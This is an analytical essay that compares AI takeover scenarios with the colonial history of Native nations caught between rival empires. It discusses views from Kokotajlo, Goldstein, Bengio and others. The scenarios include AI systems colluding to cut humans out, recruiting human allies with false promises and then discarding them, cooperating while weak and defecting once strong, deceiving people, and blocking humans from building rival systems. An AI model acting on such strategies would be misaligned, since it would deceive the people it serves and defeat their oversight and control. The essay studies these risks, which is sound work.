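In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Hanson (2022) finds it implausible that all advanced AI systems would merge to escape the checks of competition. A commenter in a forum thread about the essay, *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, replied with a comparison he had first made three years earlier. The commenter refers to the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* as his own, so he is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it and now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project.

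Kokotajlo wrote that the European powers fought one another constantly yet still divided much of the world among themselves. He imagined a Native American who expected his people to benefit from Europe's laws and balance of power, and called this man "disastrously wrong". He predicted that rival AI systems would likewise cut humans out of their deals, even while fighting each other.

Kokotajlo also doubted that humans could stay in a winning coalition for long. Humans might join most of the AI systems against one of the others, but the winners would then have to choose their next victim. As AI systems grew stronger, human partners would become more of a burden than a help. He expected each faction to recruit human supporters with false promises and to dispose of those supporters once the factions had settled their conflict.

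The treaties of 1763 and 1783 support part of this. Both gave away the land of Native nations that were not included in the talks. But one side had just lost a war each time, so neither treaty was a conspiracy between equals. For decades before 1760, France and Britain had paid for Native support instead of combining against the nations. A losing patron may also protect its allies a little, as Vaudreuil did in the surrender terms of 1760, though France could not then make Britain honor those terms.

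A related argument explains how rivals who hate each other could still exclude a weaker party. Two industrial nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to a small tribe. If the tribe offers to help one against the other, the two nations may meet many times before the tribe gets an answer. The nation that receives the offer can use it to bargain with its rival, which can then make a better one. Over many meetings, the terms shift in favour of the two nations. Critics reply that European colonisers cooperated very little and often fought. They add that a people's choice of ally mattered, and that the Cherokees, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannocks or the Pequots.

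The argument about communication is probably stronger for AI than for the empires. European officials relied on letters that took weeks to cross the Atlantic, while AI systems could exchange proposals much faster than people could read them. The choice of ally mattered little in 1761, when Amherst's cuts affected Britain's friends and former enemies alike.

AI systems might also find agreements easier to make than empires did. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fast communication and tools for inspecting one another's internal workings could help them cooperate. Sceptics answer that software able to copy itself anywhere could break a promise and escape punishment. They also expect the ability to cooperate to grow gradually, which would give people some warning. Kokotajlo suggests that real rivals may never appear, because the systems could be copies of one model with similar goals. Humans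 would then think they were bargaining with two competing powers, as Native nations had with Britain and France, when the two were really on the same side.

In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay on three Spanish and Portuguese conquerors, Kokotajlo warned that such historical cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

### Mathematicians and AI companies

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd draws a more hopeful lesson in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that about ten thousand AI agents had solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids in 88 hours. He argues that mathematicians still control whether a result is recognized as mathematics, and that AI companies want this recognition.

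Gamburd takes his strategy from Pekka Hämäläinen's book *Indigenous Continent*, which argues that Native nations kept control of most of North America well into the nineteenth century, largely by playing empires off against one another. He wants mathematicians to publicly favour a company that respects their practices over one that does not, for as long as that difference lasts. He also wants them to "prefer two Leviathans to one", even a well-behaved one, and to avoid appearing captured by one company. He acknowledges that the companies are taking a literature, not a homeland, and that nobody is being killed for it.

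In Gamburd's account, the nations east of the Mississippi lost this leverage after 1815, once Britain abandoned its Native allies and Spain gave up Florida. But around the Great Lakes, Amherst was cutting gunpowder and presents within months of the French surrender in 1760. If the comparison holds, mathematicians could lose some of what they now receive long before the last rival company disappears. They would do better to get firm commitments while the companies are still competing.

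His plan depends on the companies caring what mathematicians think. The people who run these companies want customers, employees and prizes. An AI system pursuing its own goals might have no use for a theorem's official acceptance, so the plan may work on the companies but not on the systems they build.

Guillen's proposal in *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) depends less on rivalry between AI companies. Guillen treats the big companies together as an unaccountable power and wants a new settlement between mathematicians, universities, industry and the public. This settlement could survive a merger between the companies, but somebody would have to enforce it. The Proclamation of 1763 also set rules for a stronger party, and the Crown never gave anyone enough power to make settlers obey them.

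### Bargaining with a growing power

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model close to the one that explains Amherst's war. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. One side would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the resources. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the other. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side can expect 0.4 from a war, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

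War can still break out if the sides disagree about *p*, or if either side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks AI makes both problems worse. An AI system that accepts half the resources today may be able to demand more next year, so humans would have a reason to attack while they could still win. The AI system might foresee this and strike first.

The Ohio nations had a similar reason not to wait. They were short of gunpowder and would probably have been weaker in 1765 than in 1763. But the colonial population grew over decades, which left time to make new bargains. Goldstein worries that AI could improve in sudden jumps, and he proposes capping increases in its capabilities, partly to keep the balance of power from shifting too quickly.

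Bengio and colleagues expect deals with AI systems to last only while neither side can be sure of winning. A system that sought to preserve itself might cooperate with humans while it was too weak to overpower them, then break the agreement once it no longer needed one. Amherst behaved somewhat like this once France could no longer supply the Native nations.

Goldstein's model stops being useful if AI becomes vastly stronger than humanity, because AI would then have no reason to bargain. Britain never had such an advantage around the Great Lakes, where its armies could burn a town but could not hold the country. The history is therefore relevant mainly to a period when AI systems are powerful but still need or fear humans, and nobody knows how long such a period would last.

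Agreements also need limits that both sides can recognise. Goldstein fears that AI systems and humans would lack the obvious stopping places, such as coastlines, that have helped human enemies limit their wars. Britain and the Native nations had some recognisable limits, since the Proclamation Line followed a watershed and both sides knew the custom of compensating a victim's relatives. Settlers still crossed the watershed and killed people beyond it. A clear limit will not protect humans from AI systems if the party that agrees to it cannot control everyone on its own side.

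### What humans could offer a second system

Humans' outside option would be another AI system that offered better terms, and its value would depend on how much that system wanted human help. France and Britain needed Native warriors who knew the country, hunters who brought in furs, and permission to keep forts. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems would need human industry for electricity and hardware until robots could do the work. AI systems might also want people's votes or legal permission.

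Human help may not stay valuable. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Rival systems close to that position would offer very little for human support, even if several remained. This would leave people worse off than the nations were in 1761, when the garrison at Ouiatenon got nearly all its meat from Native hunters. But a small contribution can matter when rivals are evenly matched. Britain and Spain both courted the Tunicas, who numbered only about 100.

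Humans with enough chips and data could train another AI system, whereas the Shawnees could ask France for help but could not create another empire. A dominant AI system would have good reason to stop humans from doing this, just as Gage had good reason to cut the Illinois nations off from French supplies.

### What humans could still damage

After 1760, Native nations could still burn forts and cut supply routes, and this won back some concessions from Britain even without a rival empire to play against it. Humans might have similar options, such as cutting power to data centres, stopping chip production, or refusing to maintain the machines. These threats would be strongest while AI systems ran on equipment that people operated.

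*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum post by a non-historian, gives another example of this leverage. It compares the Māori of New Zealand with Aboriginal Australians. Both suffered terribly under British settlement, but the Māori kept more of their land and won some legal recognition. They had guns, strong fortifications and leaders with whom the British could negotiate, and they were useful trading partners. These advantages could make conquest harder even without a rival empire, although Britain also colonised New Zealand about 50 years later than Australia, when more Britons had moral objections to mistreating Indigenous people. The post recommends making the ability to inflict losses visible without using violence, because Aboriginal resistance in Tasmania brought devastating reprisals.

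The nations around the lakes did not manage this, and it took Pontiac's War to change British policy. If humans had to demonstrate their power in the same way, they would need to survive doing so, and a dominant AI system might retaliate more effectively than Gage's two slow columns did.

Pontiac's warriors fought with muskets but depended on Europeans for gunpowder, which they could not make themselves. Humans could become similarly dependent if AI systems ran their weapons, communications and electricity, and only those systems could repair them. People would then have to fight a dominant AI system using tools that it supplied and could cut off first.

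### Whether a dominant system would repeat Amherst's mistake

A dominant AI system might estimate the losses from a war more accurately than Amherst did, because it could study human armies, industries and politics in great detail.

But many of Goldstein's reasons to expect misjudgement would affect both sides. There has never been a war between humans and AI, the two might analyse evidence differently, and both would have reasons to bluff. He singles out humans as prone to overconfidence because many may assume that AI systems will always be docile and that people are certain to win. In that case, humans would be underestimating AI systems as Amherst underestimated the Native nations.

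Good judgement by a dominant AI system would make an accidental war less likely, but it would not restore the benefits humans had gained from rivalry between systems. A system that understood exactly how humans could hurt it might offer them benefits to keep the peace. Or it might save resources by removing the danger, as Amherst tried to do by withholding gunpowder from Native nations.

The British could also correct a bad policy in ways that might not be possible with an AI system. Ministers recalled Amherst, and Gage learned from the war. Even under Amherst, officers such as Gorrell kept giving presents. In the same interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggested that a few companies might run a million copies each of their smartest systems, leaving about ten minds to decide almost everything. Copies of one system would probably disagree with their orders less often than British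 officers did, so people could not count on a copy to soften a bad policy as Gorrell did. Nor could anyone recall a system that was beyond human control.

### What would stand in for settlers

Settlers and speculators took more land from the Ohio nations than Amherst did. The closest counterparts to these settlers and speculators may be AI systems that do ordinary work and spread through the economy in large numbers without any plan to seize power.

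Kokotajlo imagines a similar case in Atlantis. In 1500 European traders reach the island, whose cliffs make invasion impossible, so its people decide who may land. Their laws let them use European technology but forbid them to understand it or to learn European languages. Kokotajlo added these laws because he thinks humans will be unable to keep up with AI research. The islanders buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in control.

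He was answering a sceptic who had pointed out that AI systems, unlike colonisers, are made by humans and begin by serving particular people. The Ohio country was different in this respect, because the nations there had repeatedly asked the British to leave. But even there, some Native people wanted a few of the settlers to stay and sell them corn. People may likewise welcome each AI system because it is useful and still be worse off once there are very many of them.

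Bengio and colleagues compare AI with an invasive species. A predator needs its prey to survive, but a species that competes for the same food and space does not need the native species. They think AI is more like the competitor because companies design it to do what humans do. AI systems that depend on human labour would resemble the British fur traders, who needed Native hunters. As these systems learned to do that labour themselves, they could come to resemble the farmers, who did not need the hunters.

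Rivalry might then make the problem worse. Competition between the empires slowed colonisation of the Ohio country for a time, but Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between AI companies and between countries encourages developers to build more autonomous systems with too little caution. Several systems could therefore seek human support while AI as a whole took over the work that made that support valuable. The Natchez likewise lost their land while France still needed Native allies.

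These losses could also come faster than they did in the Ohio country, where settler families had to cross the mountains and clear fields. A company can copy software almost at once, although it still needs time to build data centres and power stations.

### Divided humans

Humans might not bargain as one party. At Fort Stanwix the Six Nations protected their own towns by selling the Shawnees' hunting grounds. A government or company with influence over a dominant AI system might similarly secure its own position in ways that harm other people. The forum post on colonisation describes a less clear case in Mexico, where the Tlaxcalans sided with the Spanish against the Aztecs and won tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms. The post leaves open whether those privileges harmed other Native peoples.

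Competing AI systems would have reasons to encourage such divisions. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could become much better than humans at persuasion, and Kokotajlo expects rival systems to find lies more useful than honest offers. British promises to leave misled the Ohio nations even though they were dealing only with other people.
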